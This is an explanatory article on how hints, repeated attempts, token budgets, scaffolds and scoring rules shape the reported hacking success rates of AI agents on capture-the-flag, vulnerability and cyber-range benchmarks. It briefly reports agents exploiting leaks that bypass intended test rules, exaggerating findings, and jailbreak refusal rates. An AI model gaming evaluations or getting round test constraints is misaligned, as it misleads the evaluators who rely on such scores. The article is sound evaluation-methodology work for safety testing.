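# How hints, extra attempts and budgets change the measured hacking success of AI agents

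## What a success rate on a hacking task measures

AI developers and government institutes test language models on offensive security, which means finding flaws in software, turning those flaws into working attacks and moving through computer networks without permission. They run the tests on closed-off systems and usually publish a success rate, the share of tasks that the model completed. The rate depends on the model, but also on what the testers told it, which tools it had, how long it could work, how often it could try and what counted as success. Two careful teams can set these conditions differently.

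### Agents and scaffolds

A language model only produces text, so to attack a machine it needs software, called a scaffold, that turns the text into actions. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The model and scaffold together are called an AI agent.

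Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer and in how they handle memory. A long attack produces far more text than a model can read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text in their main experiment passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). An agent without some such method has to stop when the space runs out, or it loses track of what it found early on. Most of this team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and whose cyber tests recur below.

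### Four kinds of task and how testers score them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task hides a secret string, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, a website or an encrypted file. The agent can normally get the flag only by exploiting the weakness, so the scoring program only has to check whether the string the agent submits matches the flag. Each task counts as solved or unsolved.

In a vulnerability reproduction task, the agent must produce an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. A common automatic check runs this input on the flawed and repaired versions, and awards success if only the flawed version crashes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a looser task, in which the agent gets a code repository with a known flaw and an open-ended request to find vulnerabilities. The agent earns points for severe and usable findings, a working demonstration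 and a good written report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and OpenAI thinks this is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, the gap between the two models is weak evidence of a difference in their skill at finding flaws.

In exploit development, the agent has to turn a flaw into an attack that gains something, such as the ability to run its own commands on the target. The scoring program checks whether the agent gained that ability. ExploitBench, for example, uses flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

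A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Testers can score a range by full completion or by milestones. An attempt that stalls after step 16 gets half the marks under milestone scoring and none under completion scoring. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, a news article on AISI's results, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the full range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

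### Why anyone runs these tests

Developers use the scores to help decide whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two levels of cyber capability. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches this level.

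The Critical level is more demanding, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. It can use tools to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws not yet publicly known) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. At this level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

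Neither definition contains a percentage, so OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that would suggest a model may have reached a level. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has reached the level, find that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation by human experts and outside evaluators. If the automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further, even if the tests were weak.

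In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because its training data might have included the flaws in that benchmark, OpenAI also built a set of 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections. It had meanwhile promised to revise the framework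 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the September finding still used the definition above.

The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier, so including more challenges from that tier would have lowered both percentages without any change in the models.

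### The conditions behind a percentage

Even on a fixed set of tasks, the measured success rate is a function of six things:

- the model, including its exact version, settings and safeguards
- the information given, meaning the task description and any hints (task-specific facts that the agent would otherwise have to discover)
- the scaffold and its tools
- the budget, a limit on the tokens, steps, time or money that one attempt may use
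- the number of attempts, each an independent run from a clean environment, and whether testers average the attempts or count a task as solved if any of them succeeds
- the scoring rule, including how many answers the agent may submit and whether it learns that an answer was wrong

A published percentage applies to one particular setting of all six, and those settings often go unstated. In the AISI cyber results that McFadyen and colleagues reuse, agents made five attempts at each of 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They learned whether they had completed the task but got no feedback on partial progress. For The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens. AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Help Net Security reports, which is one-twentieth of the CTF limit and one-fortieth of the limit for The Last Ones.

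A model's name can also leave unclear which version was tested. AISI received two versions, both called Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges. OpenAI's exploit results for Astra come from a version with special access for security work. OpenAI notes that these results do not describe the default configuration, but a reader who sees only the number would not know that.

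Success rates are hardest to compare over time. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* charts scores on Cybench, a widely used public set of CTF tasks, rising from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Many of these scores come from developers' own reports on subsets of the tasks, and some older scores were adjusted downward because the models may have seen the problems in training. On the hardest of Irregular's private tasks, the success rate stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn, but the scaffolds had changed along with the models. Irregular attributes the gains to better reasoning, training data and scaffolding. The agents clearly improved, but readers can't work out from the chart how much of the improvement came from the models.

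### One model, three scores

An invented example shows how much the conditions can change a result. Suppose a test has ten CTF tasks and uses the same model, scaffold and task descriptions throughout. The agent reliably solves task 1 within 1 million tokens, and tasks 2 and 3 with between 5 and 15 million tokens each. On tasks 4 and 5, it usually follows a wrong idea to the end and only occasionally finds the right one. In this example, its first attempt at each of these two tasks fails and a later attempt succeeds. It never solves tasks 6 to 10.

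| Protocol | Token limit per attempt | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Score | Tokens allowed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 million | 1 | 1 | 10% | 20 million |
| Long | 20 million | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 200 million |
| Repeated | 20 million | 5, any success counts | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 1 billion |

All three protocols are defensible. The short protocol is cheap enough to run on every new model, and it may match the limits testers used for older ones. The long protocol avoids counting an agent as incapable when it only ran out of tokens. The repeated protocol fits an attacker who can easily retry after a failure.

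The two results still have different consequences. If a developer had set its indicative threshold at 40%, only the repeated protocol would have triggered a closer look. If the developer had published 10% last year under the short protocol and 50% this year under the repeated one, readers would see a fivefold improvement even though the model had not changed.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

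Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, budget, attempts or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could get with better elicitation. In the invented example, the short protocol left a gap of at least 40 percentage points. The repeated protocol may have left a gap too, since nobody tried a different scaffold or further training on the five unsolved tasks. Evaluators can show that a gap exists by improving the elicitation and getting a higher score, but they have no comparable way to show that it has closed, because there is always some method they haven't tried.

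Under OpenAI's policy, tests are meant to approximate everything that the adversary in question could extract from the model, so testers use the highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify it), the testers should also train it further for the task. OpenAI still treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. McFadyen and colleagues, who deliberately kept their methods simple, similarly describe their results as a floor, but only for what general techniques can draw out. They add that a scaffold made for one benchmark might get more.

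### Three claims that one score can support

The 10% from the short protocol is a correct record of what the model did in this test, provided the conditions are reported with it.

The measured success rate is badly wrong as an estimate of what the model could do with better elicitation, which is what matters for a danger threshold. To use the rate as such an estimate, an evaluator needs some reason to think that better elicitation would raise it only slightly.

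People also read these scores as forecasts of what an attacker would achieve against a defended target, but the tests differ even more from that situation. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, and AISI cautions, according to Help Net Security, that its evidence does not show how models would perform against defended enterprise systems. Irregular similarly distinguished solving a well-bounded puzzle from working in an open, uncertain environment. Using data up to November 2025, it judged agents good at individual commands but poor at deciding what to try next. Part of that judgement is now out of date because an agent has since completed the 32-step range, though a range is still a simulation.

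The forecast can be too low because real attackers can work alongside the model and correct it, and a test of an agent working alone leaves out that help. In GTG-1002, an intrusion campaign that Irregular discusses, the operators chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the key decisions, while the model helped with reconnaissance, exploit development and other work. The forecast can also be too high, because attackers who use a commercial model have to get past its safeguards. A capability test that follows OpenAI's framework uses a version with almost no refusals, so its score doesn't measure how often an attacker would be refused. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

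## Kinds of hint and what each removes from the task

Telling an agent which file contains the flaw removes the search for that file from the task, whereas raising its token limit lets it work longer on the same task. A success rate obtained with hints can therefore measure one skill well but leave another, such as finding the right file, untested.

### What counts as a hint

A hint is task-specific information that testers deliberately give an agent and that it would otherwise have to discover. Several other features of a prompt or test environment resemble hints.

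General instructions are the most common. The prompt in Fang, Bindu and colleagues' *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) encouraged the agent to be inventive and persistent. Such advice may raise the success rate, but it applies equally to every task. So does tool documentation, since a page on how to run a scanner is true for any target. If a sentence would be just as true and useful in another task from the same benchmark, it probably isn't a hint.

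Correctness feedback depends on what the agent has already tried. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects and asked agents to produce an input that triggers each one. The agent can submit an input and see whether the program crashed, but it has to come up with the input itself.

An accidental leak gives the agent the same sort of information as a hint, but the testers supply it unintentionally. In one setting of *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), agents received the titles of bug reports as hints. One title contained a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, and an agent with web access used the number to fetch the official description. The automatic scoring counted the run as a success. Task files can also contain leaks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*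 (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) used ten CyberGym tasks, and agents were supposed to test inputs only through a server. One task came with the project's build directory, and in 27 of 36 runs the agents ran the program from there.

People often use "hint" only for information beyond a benchmark's default task description. As a result, agents scored "without hints" on different benchmarks may have received very different amounts of information. In CyberGym's default setting, for example, every agent receives a description of the flaw, which is a hint under the definition above even though it is part of the standard task.

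### Eight kinds of hint

Hints differ in what they supply, and so in which skill the agent no longer needs.

| Hint | What the agent learns | Skill it no longer needs | Real attacker with similar knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which site, machine or program to attack | Choosing where to spend effort | One who has already picked a vulnerable target |
| Type | The category of weakness, such as broken access control | Deciding what to test for | One working down a list of common weaknesses |
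| Location | The file or function with the flaw | Searching the code | One with a detailed bug report or a lead from a code scanner |
| Public advisory | A description of a disclosed flaw | Discovering the flaw | One exploiting a one-day vulnerability |
| Crash trace | The chain of function calls that ended in a crash | Tracing how the program reaches the flaw | One with access to crash reports |
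| Patch | The code change that repairs the flaw | Working out the root cause | One who compares an update with the old version before everyone has installed it |
| Network layout | Which machines exist and how they connect | Reconnaissance | An insider, or an intruder who has already mapped the network |
| Subtasks | An ordered list of intermediate steps | Planning | A novice following an expert's plan |

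One hint often combines several of these. CyberGym's descriptions have a median length of 24 words, but they typically include the approximate location of the flaw, its type and its cause. Solving such a task shows that an agent can turn a diagnosis into a working input, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent could have made the diagnosis itself.

### Scope and type

Nearly every test supplies the scope, usually without comment. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compared a narrow scope with a broad one. The testers built ten web challenges modelled on real incidents and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. With one website as the target, all three models solved the same nine challenges. The testers then gave agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find flaws anywhere on it.

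The agents solved fewer challenges this way, and the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The agents jumped between subdomains and often failed to follow up a promising lead, while a human tester narrowed the search as signals appeared. A success still cost only $1 to $10. The increase is hard to generalise from because a single broad run often found several flags and the domain was known to contain flaws. A real company's network probably has many more places where an agent can waste effort, so the cost could rise more there.

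BountyBench tests the value of knowing the type. Zhang and colleagues took 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, all of them from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They gave eight agents up to three attempts per task at four levels of information:

- the code and the running system, with no information about the flaw
- the category of weakness, taken from a public list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)
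- the category and the title of the bug report
- the full bug report

The agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 12.5% without information and from 32.5% to 67.5% with the full report. Giving them only the category raised the total bounty value of the flaws the eight agents found, counting each flaw once, from $5,825 to $8,830. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the success rates might change with a different sample of systems and flaws. By that estimate, two of the eight agents had a success rate clearly above zero when given only the category, and all eight did when given the title as well.

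The category is an unusual hint because an attacker can supply it without knowing which one is correct. The list has fewer than 1,000 categories, so an attacker could run the agent once with each, starting with the most common. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's Codex coding tool, cost roughly $2.40 per task with this hint. At that price, trying the whole list on one system would cost less than $2,500. A score with the category supplied is therefore closer than it looks to what a patient attacker could achieve, although the attacker would also have to sort real successes from false alarms.

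The level of information can also change which agent looks best. The Codex agent with o3 led without information, at 12.5%, but came fourth with the full report, at 47.5%. An agent built on GPT-4.1 went from 0% without information to 55% with the report. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the true ranking may not have reversed. Still, testers who rank agents at one level have little reason to assume the same order at another.

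The gap between BountyBench's two extremes, full report and no report, is larger than the report alone would produce, for two reasons. Agents given the full report also received a script for checking whether their exploit had worked and any details needed to build the exploit, such as account credentials. Without the report, an agent that found a real flaw outside the benchmark's own list could go uncredited, because the scoring program mainly checks exploits against known patches.

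### Public advisories

Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have been made public but remain unpatched on many systems. The flaws were in websites, container software and Python packages, and the agent made five attempts at each. With the public description, it exploited 13 of the 15 at least once (87%), and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models, eight of them open-source, exploited none even with the description.

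Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, one might expect it to exploit 87% of them, or about four. This complicates Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

That comparison may be unfair to the agent, because the 87% comes from five attempts with the description. If the agent identified each of the five flaws in only one attempt, it had just one chance to exploit each, and the fair comparison is with the 40% single-attempt rate. At that rate it would exploit two of the five on average, so exploiting only one would not be surprising. The published figures don't show how often the agent identified each flaw, so the description may have helped only with the search, or it may also have helped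 the agent build the exploit.

The agent took about as many actions with the description (24.3 on average) as without it (21.3), although the task is far harder without it. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because of the limit on how much text the model could handle. If so, some of the drop from 87% to 7% occurred because the scaffold couldn't sustain a long search.

Fang and colleagues' scores are now out of date. In 2024, no open-source model solved any of their tasks. García-Carrasco and colleagues have since tested twelve configurations of open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, on their ten CyberGym tasks. Each configuration made three attempts per task with a description of the flaw, and succeeded in between 12 and 21 of its 30 runs. The smallest model succeeded in 14. The comparison is inexact because the CyberGym tasks require crashing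 a program, which is usually easier than taking control of it.

In almost every run of the same experiment that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the agent named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. Success depended on whether the agent could turn this explanation into an input that reached the vulnerable code. With the description supplied, the benchmark barely distinguished between models' ability to diagnose the flaw.

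CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 severe flaws in web applications, includes a zero-day setting, where agents get no advisory, and a one-day setting, where they get one. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a best result of up to 13% on the benchmark but don't name the setting, so a reader can't tell whether the agents had to discover the flaws in those cases.

### Crash traces and patches

CyberGym uses the same flaws at four levels of information:

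- Level 0: the vulnerable source code only
- Level 1: the code and a description of the flaw, which is the default
- Level 2: all of this and a crash trace
- Level 3: all of this, the patch and the repaired code

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at all four levels. It reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1, and the trace and the patch raised the rate considerably further. Part of the rise from level 0 to level 1 might have come from memory, since most of these flaws became public before the model's training data ended. Of the 142 flaws disclosed afterwards, GPT-4.1 reproduced five at level 0 and eight at level 1, which is also an increase, but of only three flaws.

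Researchers disagree about whether the upper levels are realistic. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose level 1 because they thought levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. They had in mind a developer who has received a bug report and needs to reproduce the problem. Wang and colleagues designed level 3 to imitate an attacker who studies a published patch and targets systems that haven't installed it. The patch would leak part of the solution in a test of the developer's work, but that attacker would normally start with it. Testers therefore need to say whom the test is meant to imitate before anyone can judge the hint.

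The most recent results come from *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark of 920 tasks built from real flaws in 139 projects. Agents attempted the tasks in two settings. In the patch-only setting, the agent received an input that triggers the flaw and the crash log, and had to repair the code. In the end-to-end setting, it received the code and the tools to build it, and had to find, trigger and repair a flaw. Shi and colleagues limited each attempt to $10 and 90 minutes, but also ran Claude Opus 4.6 without the cost limit.

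| Model | Patch-only: repaired the flaw | End-to-end: found, triggered and repaired any flaw | End-to-end: the repair also fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The end-to-end agent has to deliver more, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't measure the effect of hints alone. GPT-5.4 produced an input that crashed the program in 67.9% of tasks and completed the whole sequence in 65.9%. Once it had found and triggered a flaw, it nearly always repaired the flaw, so almost all its failures came earlier.

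The two Opus rows show that a hint can partly substitute for a larger budget. Removing the cost limit raised the patch-only rate by less than 2 percentage points and the end-to-end rate by almost 25. Searching a large codebase is expensive, and the crash input made most of the search unnecessary. The measured value of a hint will therefore be larger under a tight budget than when the agent can search for longer.

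The last column shows that hints also affect scoring. Large projects often contain several flaws, and an agent without hints may find one that the testers didn't have in mind. A test that counted only the intended flaw would have recorded about a third of GPT-5.4's successes. CyberGym's level 0 has this problem, since its automatic check counts only the flaw that the patch repairs. A description identifies the flaw that counts, so some of the improvement from level 0 to level 1 may come from agents looking for the right flaw rather than being better at finding flaws.

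The end-to-end figures are less certain because Shi and colleagues describe the setting inconsistently. They define it as withholding all information about the known flaw, but their account of a typical successful run starts with the agent picking keywords out of a vulnerability description. If some runs included such a description, the end-to-end rates partly measure success with a hint.

Even with that doubt, agents without an advisory now clearly do far better than the 7% measured in 2024. On an earlier set of 615 CyberGym-E2E tasks, no previous-generation model exceeded 22.6% end to end under the same limits. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the 65.9% is probably out of date.

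### Subtasks and network layout

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) broke each capture-the-flag task into subtasks because many complete tasks were beyond the agents of the time. Without this guidance, the best agents solved only tasks that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less. Subtasks measure the partial progress of agents that fail most tasks, which an all-or-nothing score would miss.

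Subtasks provide both partial credit and hints, but testers can separate the two. They can hide the list of steps from the agent and use it only for scoring, as with the milestones in a cyber range, so that the agent still has to plan the attack. When the agent can see the list, each step also tells it what to do next, so a model that completes four of five subtasks might have completed none of them from the task description alone. Cybench mostly no longer needs subtasks, since the best agents on Irregular's chart were solving most of the complete tasks by late 2025.

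In a cyber range, a map of the network removes the need to discover which machines exist, and it may also reveal the likely order of attack. A starting foothold, which AISI's ranges provide, removes an earlier stage, the initial break-in. A foothold mainly gives access rather than information, but testers should still report it because, like a hint, it removes part of the task.

Most of the comparisons so far changed something besides the hint, such as the required output, the scoring or the tools. AgentCyberRange is an attempt to better isolate the effect of hints by running six agents with and without them under the same limits.

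### Help from a person

All the hints above are fixed before the attempt starts. A person watching the agent can give any of them at any moment, and can choose the one that solves the problem the agent has just run into, so human help has no set limit on how much of the task it removes. It is also hard to reproduce, because two people would step in at different points.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, examined how much expertise a person still needs. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to attempt a set of CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the AI help, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

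For the 2026 study, the researchers reran the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person intervened only minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

Restarting a stuck process gives the agent no information about the target, so it is not a hint. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent needed no expert guidance on these challenges. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the title, because no novices took part in the second study. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same result. That is plausible given such simple prompts, but a novice might give up early, misread the output or steer the agent in the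 wrong direction.

Comparing the two studies can't show what caused the improvement either, because the later models were newer, they worked as agents instead of chatbots, and people took little part in the process. The 2025 models might have done much better if they had been able to run commands themselves. Testing an August 2025 model in the same agent scaffold would be an easy way to find out. To learn how much people help or hinder the agent, researchers would need to compare novices using the 2026 agent with the agent working alone.

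Sperisen and colleagues also saw an accidental leak, in which one model used progress another model had already made on the same target, saving time and money. They present this as a realistic danger, since attackers could also build on earlier break-ins. But it is a measurement flaw, because the attempt did not start from a clean environment and its time and cost are therefore too low.

### Hard cases

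**Naming the right tool.** One of the Wiz and Irregular challenges required finding a folder that its owner had left open to the internet. The agents had standard security tools, but they wrote their own scripts to try likely folder names and failed when the right name wasn't on their list. Telling the agent to use a folder-scanning tool on this challenge would be a hint, because it reveals that a hidden folder matters. Giving the agent a general guide to all its tools on every challenge would be ordinary elicitation, even if the guide contained the same sentence. Testers who improve their prompts after reading failed runs can easily move from elicitation to hinting.

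**Saying that a flaw exists.** Every CTF task implies that there is something to find. This is a hint because it is not true of software chosen at random. The practical check from the start of this section misses it because it is true of every task in the benchmark. The hint encourages the agent to keep going when a real attacker might reasonably stop. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that agents without a flag to look for reported more false positives and exaggerated minor findings.

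This hint does little to distort comparisons between agents, since all of them receive it, but it matters more for forecasts about real targets. Wang and colleagues removed the hint by running agents on the latest versions of 431 projects, where nobody knew whether there were flaws to find. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which the researchers traced to 22 previously unknown flaws. These results don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed.

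**Explaining a failure.** Shi and colleagues gave agents a second attempt at failed end-to-end tasks, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. Telling an agent that its answer was wrong is correctness feedback, but explaining why becomes a hint if the explanation contains facts about the target that the agent had not yet discovered. The second attempt could have raised the rate even without the explanation. Shi and colleagues think this effect was small because agents tended to repeat their mistakes, but they give no success rate for a second attempt without feedback.

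**Misleading hints** can lower the success rate. Wiz Research and Irregular used an agent to investigate a real security incident and gave it three directories from an initial scan. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, kept to those directories and found nothing. A human investigator ran a wider scan and found the exposed service elsewhere in about five minutes. The testers concluded that agents starting from partial results sometimes limit their search to them. They did not run the agent without the three directories, so it might have failed anyway.

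## Six agents tested with and without hints under the same limits

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University, tested six agents at three levels of information. Each agent kept the same scaffold and tools throughout, so readers can compare its results across the levels.

### The web and range tracks

In the web track, the agent attacks one of 15 real web applications from outside, without seeing the source code. The applications contain 110 listed flaws of 17 types. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-days that the researchers had reported to the developers, and the researchers planted the other 36. One attempt covers all the listed flaws in an application, about seven on average. The agent gets credit for a flaw only if it submits a working demonstration aimed at the listed web address.

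The range track has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The agent tries to take over as many machines as it can and leaves a marker file on each one as proof. Some networks run antivirus software or have a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Liu and colleagues call this track "post-exploitation", the usual term for what an attacker does after breaking in. But the agent receives only the addresses of the outward-facing machines and has to break into the first one, whereas AISI's ranges give the agent an initial foothold.

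Each agent made three attempts at every target at each level. An attempt could last up to 150 steps on the web track and 500 on the ranges, with a two-hour timeout on both. The full design comes to 1,242 runs.

Agents tested without hints still get some guidance. The web prompt lists types of flaw and the effect that proves each one. The range prompt outlines the general course of an attack and mentions decoys. These general instructions may reduce the value of the hints that follow.

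### Results at each level

| Track | Information given | GPT-5.5, single attempt | GPT-5.5, any of three | Six-agent average, single attempt | Six-agent average, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | No hints | 16.1% | 28.2% | 10.4% | 19.5% |
| Web | Location of each flaw | 32.1% | 47.3% | 19.3% | 31.7% |
| Web | Location and type | 33.0% | 43.6% | 20.4% | 35.0% |
| Ranges | No hints | 31.7% | 43.9% | 14.8% | 22.8% |
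| Ranges | Network layout | 32.5% | 43.9% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Ranges | Layout and known weaknesses | 46.3% | 68.3% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had the highest single-attempt success rate at every level of both tracks. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these percentages are dated, and hints may affect newer agents differently.

Liu and colleagues label the single-attempt rates above "Pass@3 (Avg.)". Each is the average success rate of three separate attempts, so it estimates pass@1. They label the any-of-three rate, which most researchers would call pass@3, "Pass@3 (Max)". A reader who mistook the headline 16.1% for the any-of-three rate would understate that rate by 12 percentage points.

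The paper's "Pass@1" column appears to show the result of one run. In that column, GPT-5.5's web rate falls from 36.4% to 31.8% when the agent learns the type of each flaw as well as its location. The average of three runs rises slightly, so the fall is probably due to chance.

### How many machines the range percentages cover

Liu and colleagues count 43 machines on the intended attack paths and 113 decoys, but the published percentages imply that only 41 machines were scored. GPT-5.5's 31.7%, 43.9% and 46.3% correspond to 13, 18 and 19 machines out of 41, and every other any-of-three rate on the ranges also corresponds to a whole number of machines out of 41. The paper doesn't explain the difference between 41 and 43. A note describes the figures as averages over the eight ranges, but averages of eight separate percentages would be unlikely to all fit this pattern. The number is difficult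 to check because the range files, on OpenCyberRange's *PostExploitBench* download page, are available only after a manual review.

With 41 machines, the 95% interval, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 20% to 47% for GPT-5.5's 31.7% and from about 32% to 61% for its 46.3% with the fullest hints. The hints may still have had an effect despite this overlap, because the same machines appear at both levels and a machine-by-machine comparison would be more sensitive. All six agents also improved with the fullest hints, which makes a chance result less likely.

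However, Wilson's method treats the machines as independent. But an agent that fails to enter a network also fails on every machine behind the entrance, so the results provide less evidence than 41 independent tests would. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, deals with a similar problem by resampling whole code repositories instead of single tasks. Resampling whole ranges would probably give wider intervals than those above, because there are only eight ranges.

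### What matched prompts and limits control

Liu and colleagues used matched prompts, which gave every agent the same instructions and information. Every agent also had the same attacking machine, with the same security tools and short notes on how to use them. The testers reset the targets between runs and scored all agents by the same rules. Extra information or a better scanner therefore can't explain why GPT-5.5 came first.

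Four of the models ran in their own developers' scaffolds, and the other two, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The table shows the range results without hints. The paper labels its cost column only "M", which presumably means millions of tokens.

| Model | Scaffold | Single-attempt rate | Tokens per attempt (millions) | Minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 31.7% | 37.4 | 85 |
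| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 15.0% | 40.0 | 92 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 13.0% | 21.8 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 12.2% | 20.0 | 81 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11.4% | 17.8 | 111 |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 5.7% | 18.2 | 104 |

**Scaffolds.** GPT-5.5's rate is twice that of Opus, and some of the difference could come from the Codex scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) ("harness" means scaffold) cites research in which changing the scaffold affected results more than changing the model, and reversed the models' ranking. Other tests found smaller effects. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex appeared to help agents complete longer tasks than METR's own scaffolds did, at least with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, switching from a simple scaffold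 to one of three others didn't improve any of four models, and it clearly lowered the success rate in 5 of 12 comparisons.

There is less evidence from hacking tasks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models in a uniform scaffold and again in their developers' own. GPT-5.5 went from redirecting the program's execution in the uniform scaffold to running its own code in the developer's scaffold, an important step for an attacker, but it did so on only one of 41 browser flaws. Liu and colleagues also tested PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, on range tasks that all six agents had failed without hints, and it failed them too.

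These results make it unlikely that Codex alone doubled GPT-5.5's rate, but they can't rule it out. Running GPT-5.5 and Opus in the same scaffold would test this directly. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of cheating on machine-learning tasks, did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their rates moved by 4 to 5 points in opposite directions, and neither change was statistically significant.

Equal step limits allow very unequal amounts of work, because a step can contain a short command or a long stretch of reasoning. On the ranges, GPT-5.5 and Opus used about twice as many tokens per attempt as the other four agents. The extra tokens may partly explain their higher scores, or the two agents may have used more tokens because they got further into the networks and had more to do.

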